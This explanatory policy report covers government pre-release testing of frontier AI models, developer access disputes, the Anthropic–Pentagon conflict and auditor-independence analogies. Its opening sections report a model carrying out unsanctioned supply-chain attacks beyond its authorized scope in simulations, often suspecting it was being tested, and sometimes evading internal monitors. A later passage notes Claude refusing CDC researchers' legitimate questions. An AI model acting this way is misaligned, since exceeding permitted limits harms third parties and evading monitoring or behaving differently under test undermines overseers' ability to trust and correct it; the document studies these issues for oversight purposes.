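A less worrying explanation is that Astra attacked because it had worked out that the targets were fake. It often mentioned that possibility in its reasoning and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. But UK AISI pointed out that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits. The institute was still running experiments on this question when OpenAI launched the model.

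OpenAI's own test gave a much more reassuring result. In its launch announcement, OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model". It reported that, when given a difficult or impossible task, Astra went beyond its authorized target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had designed the test after its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Both sets of results can be correct because the tests differed. The system card describes a test in which OpenAI placed a vulnerable server beside the permitted target, while UK AISI's exercise included a way onto the internet. A model may leave the server alone and still misuse the internet connection. A developer naturally tests for a repeat of its last accident, so an outside tester who tries something different is useful.

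#### What OpenAI did with the finding

OpenAI published the result and released the model. After a recommendation from an internal safety group, its leadership had judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch. OpenAI had also recognized before the launch that its safeguards had to cover both misuse by criminals and harmful actions by the model itself.

One of those safeguards addresses the danger that UK AISI found. OpenAI added a system that monitors the public version's reasoning and actions and intervenes when it detects severe misconduct. OpenAI describes this system as an extension of its existing internal monitoring and, in its summary of UK AISI's test, mentions no changes made in response. It found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when instructed to.

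OpenAI had a reasonable case for launching. The attacks took place in simulations, clear instructions nearly eliminated them, and the company's other tests showed an improvement over the previous model. The case for waiting was that UK AISI didn't yet know whether Astra would behave the same way in a realistic setting. OpenAI alone decided to launch, though people who maintain and use open-source software would bear much of the harm if it was wrong.

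Customers could easily have missed the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) finding that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. One of the seven main points in OpenAI's launch-day summary, *Safety overview* (2026), is that Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorized scope, but the summary doesn't mention UK AISI's result. UK AISI announced it on September 28, 25 days after the launch.

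Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had only three days to test a near-final version of Astra, with high-volume access for two of them. It found low rates of misconduct, but Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about how the model would behave.

### When a developer doesn't hand over the model

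Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, without first giving UK AISI access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that similar American organizations did receive the model. According to ITPro, this was the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of its pre-release testing.

The omission mattered because Mythos 5.1 was the kind of model UK AISI most wanted to examine. Anthropic considered it and a related model, Fable 5.1, the strongest at hacking of any models it had released. Mythos 5.1 also had relaxed safeguards, although restricting it to approved partners reduced the danger to the public.

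Anthropic's reason remains unconfirmed. One obvious possible explanation is the Trump administration's reported request that American developers stop sharing unreleased models with Britain. But UK AISI tested Astra before its launch in the same week. If the request explains Anthropic's decision, either it came too late to affect Astra's testing or the two companies responded differently.

Anthropic's earlier behavior gave no reason to expect this. The company had provided UK AISI with deep access in 2025 and with snapshots of Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. There is no sign that it had stopped caring about safety by September. But after the export-control episode in June, it had good reason to worry about its relationship with Washington, and a developer can put another government's wishes first even when it shares a testing institute's goals.

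The British government avoided criticizing the company in public. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that UK AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic, and pointed to the test of Astra as evidence that the institute still examined the most advanced models. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that the refusal caused private concern among British officials and at the institute. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) also cites these sources. The government has a reason not to complain publicly, because the institute will want access to Anthropic's next model.

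### Has a government finding ever stopped a release?

The public accounts of these tests don't describe a developer postponing or canceling a launch because of what CAISI or UK AISI found. The US government suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 and delayed GPT-5.6, but CAISI was only peripherally involved in those decisions, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI seems to have tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 days before they went offline and to have had little influence on the outcome.

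A lack of known delays is weak evidence that testing has no effect on launches. A developer may have changed a launch date without announcing it. If a company postponed a release by a week to patch a jailbreak, outsiders would probably never know about the earlier date. Testers may also have seldom found problems serious enough to justify a delay, or found them early enough for the developer to fix them before launch.

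In September, OpenAI abandoned the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in the company's own tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

UK AISI had found a similar problem in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released. One possible explanation for the different decisions is that OpenAI acts on its own tests and disregards the government's, but there are others. The problem in GPT-6.1 Astra may have been worse. OpenAI was also already selling GPT-6 Astra, so holding back an update probably cost it less than holding back a new flagship would have. And UK AISI's finding may have encouraged OpenAI to look harder for the same behavior in the next model, in which case the government's test contributed to the later decision.

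The decision shows that OpenAI was willing to give up a launch for safety. But an outside institute has no say in how much evidence is enough. OpenAI's managers know how their own staff designed a test and can order more experiments the same day. They may find it easier to discount a result from a simulation that someone else built, especially just before a launch.

### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

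The individual cases involve only a few developers. A wider study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored sixteen companies on whether they had kept eight earlier voluntary commitments, some of which concerned testing. Fifteen of the companies made these commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024.

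The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company shared information with the government. A company earned a point only if it had published its own evidence by December 31, 2024. Two researchers independently answered the 30 questions for each of 16 companies. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording. If people who have studied the promises closely disagree this often, a company and a government could easily disagree too.

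The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. Some promises produced far more evidence than others.

| What a company had to show | Companies that earned the point, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reports what its models can do | 16 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
| It belongs to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
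| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Its red teaming covers all the risks named in the commitments | 2 |
| It has a program to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| It supports efforts to help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, which they received for signing their 2024 memoranda with CAISI. The point therefore shows that an agreement existed, but not how much access the testers received or whether anyone acted on the results. Google and Microsoft now have agreements with CAISI, so they would probably earn the point under the same rule.

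#### What the scores leave out

A company may have scored zero because it did nothing or because it didn't publish what it did. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, so a company could have kept the other seven without disclosing it and still scored badly.

Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero for protecting model weights, and the average was 17%. The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but only the lower figure matches its scores for individual companies. A developer has a strong commercial reason to protect its model weights from theft and a good security reason not to publish how it does so, so a low score is at least as likely to reflect secrecy as neglect. Some of the companies also do little model development, so the promise to protect model weights hardly applied to them.

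Other scores are probably too generous. The commitment on labeling AI-generated images and sound had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that made no image or sound models received full marks. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for steps towards a commitment even if the company also acted against it.

A high score also doesn't show that the commitments changed a company's behavior. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the early signers' business practices already fit the commitments better. If they are right, the scores partly measure which companies already shared the government's aims.

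### Why successes are easier to see than failures

Most public information about repairs comes from the companies that made them. When OpenAI and Anthropic described their work with the institutes in September 2025, UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that both companies had provided in-depth access, then referred readers to the companies' posts for details. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) did the same. The institutes have to protect confidential information, but this arrangement lets the developers choose which findings to make public.

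Developers tend to publicize good results and have little to gain from announcing that they refused access, handed over a model late or launched with a known problem. The cases that become public therefore differ systematically from the rest.

The number of repairs developers announce does not show how many flaws they left unrepaired. Suppose an institute reports 40 serious flaws and the developers announce six repairs. They may have repaired 30 flaws before launch and announced one repair in five, which leaves 10 unrepaired, or repaired only six and announced them all, which leaves 34.

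CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations doesn't measure how many models the testing improved. NIST doesn't separate tests done before release from those done after, or say how many tests found a serious problem and how many of those problems the developers fixed. The count also wouldn't include any test that a developer refused.

The developers' technical reports for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several flaws that UK AISI found and none from CAISI, as Transformer observed. One likely reason is that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. But CAISI found serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent with a small team, and it can do some of its testing in classified settings, so its findings may just be less visible. In June 2026, the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, although its joint report with UK AISI on Kimi K3 was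 published later.

Some unfavorable findings do become public. OpenAI included UK AISI's finding about Astra in its system card, though readers had to search a very long technical document to find it. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times about Mythos 5.1, and the public might never have heard about it without that leak. To judge how much the tests achieve, outsiders would need to know how many serious flaws each institute reported before a launch and how many of those the developer had fixed by launch day. Publishing those two totals would not help an attacker.

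## What are the government's own interests in the test?

A government that tests AI models also buys them, promotes the companies that make them, and competes with other governments for access to them. In 2026, the US government tested Anthropic's models, tried to push the company out of defense work, and asked it to keep new models from British testers. A testing partnership can therefore fail because of the government's other aims, even if both sides want safe models.

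### What the Pentagon bought

In July 2025, the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. CAISI has testing agreements with the same four companies. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of contract paperwork, much of it heavily redacted, which the outlet sued to obtain. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from combat and intelligence to logistics.

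Under the contracts, the department could also give the companies test datasets for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would comment on the department's AI strategy and forecast the risks of their own future models, so that the military could avoid "strategic surprise".

A government agency buying a model has good reason to share its test questions with the developer, because it wants the model to do well on the agency's own tasks, while a safety institute has to keep its questions secret. A government that does both has to make sure that its safety test questions don't reach a developer through its purchasing office.

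The risk forecasts partly serve the same purpose as pre-release testing, but the developer makes the assessment. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that the public needed independent assessments. The forecasts could still help an independent tester, since a developer's engineers may know where a model is most likely to go wrong.

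Being a customer can strengthen the government's interest in testing. An army that runs a model on its classified networks would be badly harmed if an enemy hijacked the model. But a military customer may also want a model that refuses fewer requests. Two of the documents indicate that the department asked OpenAI to minimize refusals. The department and OpenAI said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision, so the documents show at most that someone proposed it.

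The government may also want to use a capability that its testers consider dangerous. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the department's suppliers allowed offensive cyber operations. When testers find that a model is unusually good at breaking into networks, the danger they have found is also a possible weapon for another part of the government. Officials therefore won't always want a developer to remove the capabilities that testers find, though nothing public suggests that this has distorted a test.

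### The dispute with Anthropic

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the largely undisputed history of the government's quarrel with Anthropic. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and the company had received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Its terms always barred the defense department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these terms and couldn't directly see how the department used the model.

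In fall 2025, the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in emails that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated AI. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

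On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defense contracts because of dangers such as spying or sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

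At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

#### The government's reasons

The department justified its actions in a four-page memorandum, most of which rested on the claim that Anthropic could access Claude after the military had installed it. The government later backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. The department's remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

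A better argument for the government's position comes from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government. He says a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but can't expect to be embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Elected officials, unlike Amodei, answer to the public for how the military fights.

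This is a good reason for the department to choose another supplier. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter reported that the Pentagon had reached agreements with seven other AI companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. But it doesn't justify requiring a contractor that makes aircraft parts to stop using Claude for its payroll.

#### Two courts, two answers

The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On August 27, the California judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The ruling canceled one designation and the wider ban on doing business with the company, but left the department free to choose its suppliers.

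The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, and it found nothing in this law that required the supplier to have bad intentions. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did require bad intentions.

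The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests that the CDC was dissatisfied.

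A safety tester might see such refusals as evidence that a filter works, or as a drawback of a strict one. The appeals court took them as evidence that Claude might fail the military in an emergency. Both judgments can be reasonable, because a filter that protects the public from criminals can also obstruct a government scientist. A developer that strengthens its filters after a government test now has to consider that another part of the government may count the extra refusals against it.

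The reasoning could also apply to any other developer that trains and updates its own model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send it updates. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

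On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not ruled by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless a court intervenes, the department can keep removing Anthropic's products from its systems.

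#### What the dispute cost

The lost contract itself mattered little to Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year in May 2026. Even the contract's full $200 million would be less than half of one percent of that.

The greater threat was losing other customers. Some defense contractors stopped using Claude after Hegseth's announcement. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The publicity also attracted customers, and the day after the announcement Claude was the most popular free app in Apple's American store.

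Other officials kept working with Anthropic. CAISI tested its models, and the California judge noted in August that the government was still discussing work with the company on its Mythos model "in an array of sensitive contexts". A developer in this position is dealing with officials who have different goals, so it may trust the scientists who test its model and still worry about who else will learn what it tells them.

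### Promoting the companies under test

CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in the US government, and it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose mission is to create conditions for economic growth. That mission is compatible with honest testing, because a dangerous flaw in a leading American model could hurt the industry as well as the public. But an official who helps a company sell its products abroad may find it awkward to tell the same company that it should delay its next launch.

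Some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to another department for this reason, according to Transformer, which argues for a stronger CAISI. The possibilities include the Departments of Energy, State and Defense. All three have other interests too. For example, the Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and the Defense Department buys their models.

Britain's aims are similarly mixed. Its memorandum with Google DeepMind covers both testing and the possible use of Gemini in government departments. A clause keeps participation separate from bids for government business, but the ministry still has its own reasons to avoid a quarrel. If UK AISI complained publicly about poor access, the complaint could disrupt talks about school software or research tools.

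UK AISI is also useful to British diplomacy. In September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham used a trip to the United Nations to argue that the institute should play a leading role in AI regulation and safety, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. That argument is more persuasive if the institute can see the best models early, and American companies make most of them. Britain therefore has reason to value access even when it is too shallow for a good test.

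### Who gets to test first?

The same week, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which summarizes Politico's report. A senior official explained that "they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model.

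CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* noted that Politico relied on that official and one other person, both unnamed. A British official, also unnamed, then confirmed the report to Bloomberg. This confirmation makes the account fairly reliable, because the British government stood to lose access.

The White House wanted time to secure American systems before anyone abroad received the models. This concern is reasonable even with a close ally, because a model that finds software flaws can help an attacker, and an unreleased model is more likely to leak when more organizations hold it. But the policy also had a downside for Americans. UK AISI has found flaws that developers missed, and if it receives a model too late to test it before launch, American customers get a less thoroughly tested product.

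Politico's account may also explain why UK AISI got early access to GPT-6 Astra but not to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The White House had reportedly asked for the first look, which would not rule out sharing a model later. If American testers finished with Astra early enough, OpenAI could have given it to UK AISI without ignoring the request. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Nobody has published the dates that would confirm this explanation.

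The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had dropped the request. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to The Straits Times.

### Political control of CAISI

In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company but names no source for this. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* confirms that he lost the job within days but gives no reason. His replacement resigned after a few months. In November, CAISI still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

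In May, the Commerce Department took down the part of its website describing CAISI's new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It gave no explanation, according to Transformer. The agreements appear to still be in effect, since two unnamed people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models.

By August, members of Congress were asking why the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June. A joint report with UK AISI came out later, but it was about Kimi K3, a Chinese model. One exception isn't enough to show a policy of treating Chinese models differently, but a department that promotes American companies has less to lose from a report on a Chinese competitor.

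The halt also makes it hard to tell whether political decisions follow the technical evidence. The public could not tell whether officials suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a warning from CAISI's testers or despite a finding that the models were no more dangerous than their competitors.

#### Why did the government suspend Anthropic's models?

The Commerce Department's order barred foreign nationals from using the two models, inside or outside the United States, and Anthropic responded by switching them off for everyone. Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people close to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Transformer cites few named sources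 for this account, so each person's role remains uncertain.

The treatment of OpenAI suggests that the suspension was more than further punishment after the February dispute. OpenAI reportedly finalized its agreement for classified military work on February 27, the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, yet the administration also delayed GPT-5.6. Officials had apparently become worried about what any model of this strength could do. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts also thought the controls on Anthropic were meant to keep Mythos from the Chinese government.

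Still, Anthropic fared worse than OpenAI. OpenAI could begin with a preview for approved partners, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product three days after launch. This could be because the models differed, because Anthropic had already launched while OpenAI had waited, or because of the government's attitude to Anthropic. Without published assessments, outsiders can't tell these explanations apart, and other developers have to consider that political standing may matter.

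### Money and staff

AP puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, while Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026. Transformer's figure is higher because it counts both $10 million from Congress and half of another $10 million that CAISI borrowed from a federal technology fund for use over two years.

AP and Transformer compare the American and British budgets differently, but their figures imply similar budgets for UK AISI. AP says that CAISI has about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, which would put UK AISI's at about $80 million if CAISI's is $10 million. Transformer says that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's budget, which would be almost $90 million if CAISI's is $15 million.

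CAISI also has less than a third of UK AISI's staff, though Transformer reports that many people consider its technical staff among the best in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, formerly led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. But a small team has to choose which models and dangers to examine, and it depends more on what developers are willing to provide, such as the staff and computing power that Anthropic offered after the June suspension. Relying on a company's engineers and computers to do the work makes it hard to press that company for deeper access.

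A bill that a House committee took up in June would raise CAISI's annual funding to $20 million, but UK AISI would still have at least four times as much. Another draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million. OpenAI, which says it wants capable testers, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money. The company would also benefit if a better-staffed CAISI finished its tests sooner.

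### Would it help to move CAISI closer to the White House?

On October 12, CNA, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the change necessary. AP reported in November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both reports rely on unnamed officials, and AP's sources were former officials who knew of the discussions.

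Supporters of the move argue that it could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The June episode supports their argument, because CAISI had little influence on people who could speak directly to the president. If a tester had been present, they could have explained whether the weakness in Fable 5 gave attackers anything new.

Britain also shows that testers can be close to political leaders and still produce useful work. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the government's cybersecurity agency. In Transformer's view, the institute has more influence across its government than CAISI has across its own. It still publishes findings that developers might prefer to keep private, such as Astra's simulated attacks on open-source projects.

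CAISI would move closer to politicians after losing its ability to publish freely. Critics told AP that officials might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has done so, but a softened conclusion would be hard to detect if CAISI's reports stay inside the government. Publishing a report makes it harder for politicians to misrepresent what the testers found.

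Influence that depends on access to particular people can also disappear when they leave. Trump has since nominated Kirsten Davies to lead the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. She may be more or less interested in CAISI than Cairncross. No law sets out CAISI's present duties, so its role can change with the people above it.

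### How fear of reprisal affects what developers tell testers

Suppose that a developer discovers a weakness in its filters before the government does. If it tells the testers, they can help to fix the problem, but officials may hear of it and suspend the model. If it keeps quiet, officials may still find out in some other way. The developer gains by telling the testers if:

**H > (t − u) × K**

H is the value of the testers' help and K is the cost of a suspension. The chance of a suspension is t if the developer tells the testers and u if it doesn't.

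In the earlier cost-of-delay example, each day without sales cost $10 million, so an 18-day suspension like Fable 5's would cost $180 million. Suppose the testers' help is worth $5 million, which is also an invented figure. The developer will then keep quiet if telling the testers raises the chance of a suspension by more than about 2.8 percentage points. If telling them would raise the chance from 4% to 10%, for example, the developer gives up help worth $5 million to avoid an additional expected loss of $10.8 million.

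Fear can also make a developer more open. If officials respond calmly to weaknesses the developer reports and harshly to ones it hides, u will be larger than t, and the developer will report weaknesses even if the testers offer no help. CAISI's scientists can promise to treat a disclosure sensibly, but they can't make that promise for the White House or the Commerce Department. Moving CAISI closer to the White House might reduce t, because the testers could calm an overreaction, or increase it, because political staff would hear about more weaknesses.

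Officials can easily see whether a company has signed an agreement or delivered a model on time, but it is harder for them to tell whether its engineers have mentioned everything they know. A frightened developer may therefore become more compliant with the requirements officials can check while telling them less of what it knows.

There is some evidence that developers have become more compliant. After the suspension in June, Anthropic offered the government earlier access to its models, and in September it appears to have followed the request to keep Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. The evidence that developers have become less candid is weaker, and much of it comes from people who support Anthropic's case. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials argue that companies can't keep their safety commitments if any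 safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the appeals court the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

Anthropic kept its two restrictions, criticized the government in public and sued. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it, though only in a personal capacity. But public defiance by a company with $47 billion in annual revenue is weak evidence of what an engineer will volunteer in a private meeting with testers. Amodei's emails about Claude's limits are now part of a court record, and the appeals court cited Anthropic's objection to a possible military operation as a reason to uphold its exclusion. A developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that being frank with one part of the government can hurt the company when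 another part is looking for reasons to exclude it.

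## What happened in other industries where firms help arrange their own checks?

When a firm chooses, pays or employs the people who check it, the results tend to lean in its favor. The best evidence is a randomized trial in India, where new rules on how pollution auditors were chosen and paid removed most of their false reports. Research on aircraft, medicines and credit ratings mostly fits this pattern, but it is weaker or more disputed.

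### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of factories with a high potential to pollute. Each factory hires and pays a private audit firm. The auditors visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and send their report to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

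Auditors, factories and the board all agreed that the reports were unreliable, according to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. This was despite rules that looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could take away a dishonest auditor's certificate. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000, and many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

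Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the findings. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

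Toward the end of the second year, the engineers also took measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare what auditors reported with what the plants actually emitted.

#### What the auditors had been reporting

The legal limit for fine particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met it, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Of the auditors' figures, 73% fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' figures. If plants had been keeping their emissions just under the limit, the engineers' readings would have clustered there too. The auditors seem to have written down figures low enough to pass but high enough not to look suspicious.

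Across all pollutants, about 56% of the readings at these plants were within the limit, and auditors falsely reported another 29% as compliant. The new system reduced these false reports by about 23 percentage points, or 80%.

The researchers looked at audit firms that worked under both systems (9 in the first year and 15 in the second), because more honest auditors might have volunteered for the new one. These firms reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Their attitude to clean water presumably didn't change from plant to plant, so how much they shared the regulator's goals can't easily explain the difference.

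#### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how far readings typically are from their average.) Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system affect the estimate. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

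The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, and the increase could be due to chance. Plants that had been slightly over the limit apparently changed little, while the dirtiest ones reduced their pollution.

The board's penalties may explain why the dirtiest plants feared an honest report. The board threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in under 10% of cases when its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% when the reading was more than ten times the limit. The threats were credible because the board had disconnected the utilities of about one plant in ten in the year before the trial.

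#### Why nobody can say which change did the work

The researchers introduced the changes together, and they had too few plants to test each one separately. Some of the changes might do little on their own. If auditors earn more but nobody rechecks their work, they can keep the extra money and go on inventing figures. If engineers recheck the work but plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor win business.

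Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. This suggests that the bonus helped, but no group of plants received everything except the bonus, so another change at the same time could be responsible. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors at plants under the old system became more accurate soon after an engineer rechecked one of their audits.

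The bonus probably wasn't enough by itself. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking real readings instead of inventing them cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant, but the highest rate of pay was only 17,500 rupees above the lowest. On these average figures, an auditor who cared only about that year's money would have skipped the work and accepted the lowest rate. Fear of losing future assignments or a certificate may also have motivated auditors to do the work.

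The researchers estimate that the new system costs about $1,300 more per plant and brings $7,300 in benefits, but call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the engineers might start colluding with the auditors over a period longer than the trial's two years. The board adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

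### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

Gujarat's auditors worked for separate firms, but in American aircraft certification, the manufacturer employs many of the people who do the checking. An airline can't carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. The FAA authorizes some of Boeing's engineers to check parts of the design on its behalf. Boeing selects these engineers and pays their salaries, while the FAA supervises their work and can refuse to certify the design.

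The FAA certified the first 737 MAX on March 8, 2017 (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, 2020). It was the twelfth model derived from the original 737, so the FAA amended an existing certificate. A MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and one operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed less than five months later, killing 157. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor led the plane's software to push its nose down repeatedly.

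In the investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX, staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing's engineers for faulty technical assumptions, Boeing's management for a lack of transparency, and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight", according to the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure, a culture of concealment and "conflicted representation" among the main factors. An engineer who represents the FAA but works for Boeing has such a conflict, because raising a problem can delay the aircraft and hurt the company that pays the engineer's salary.

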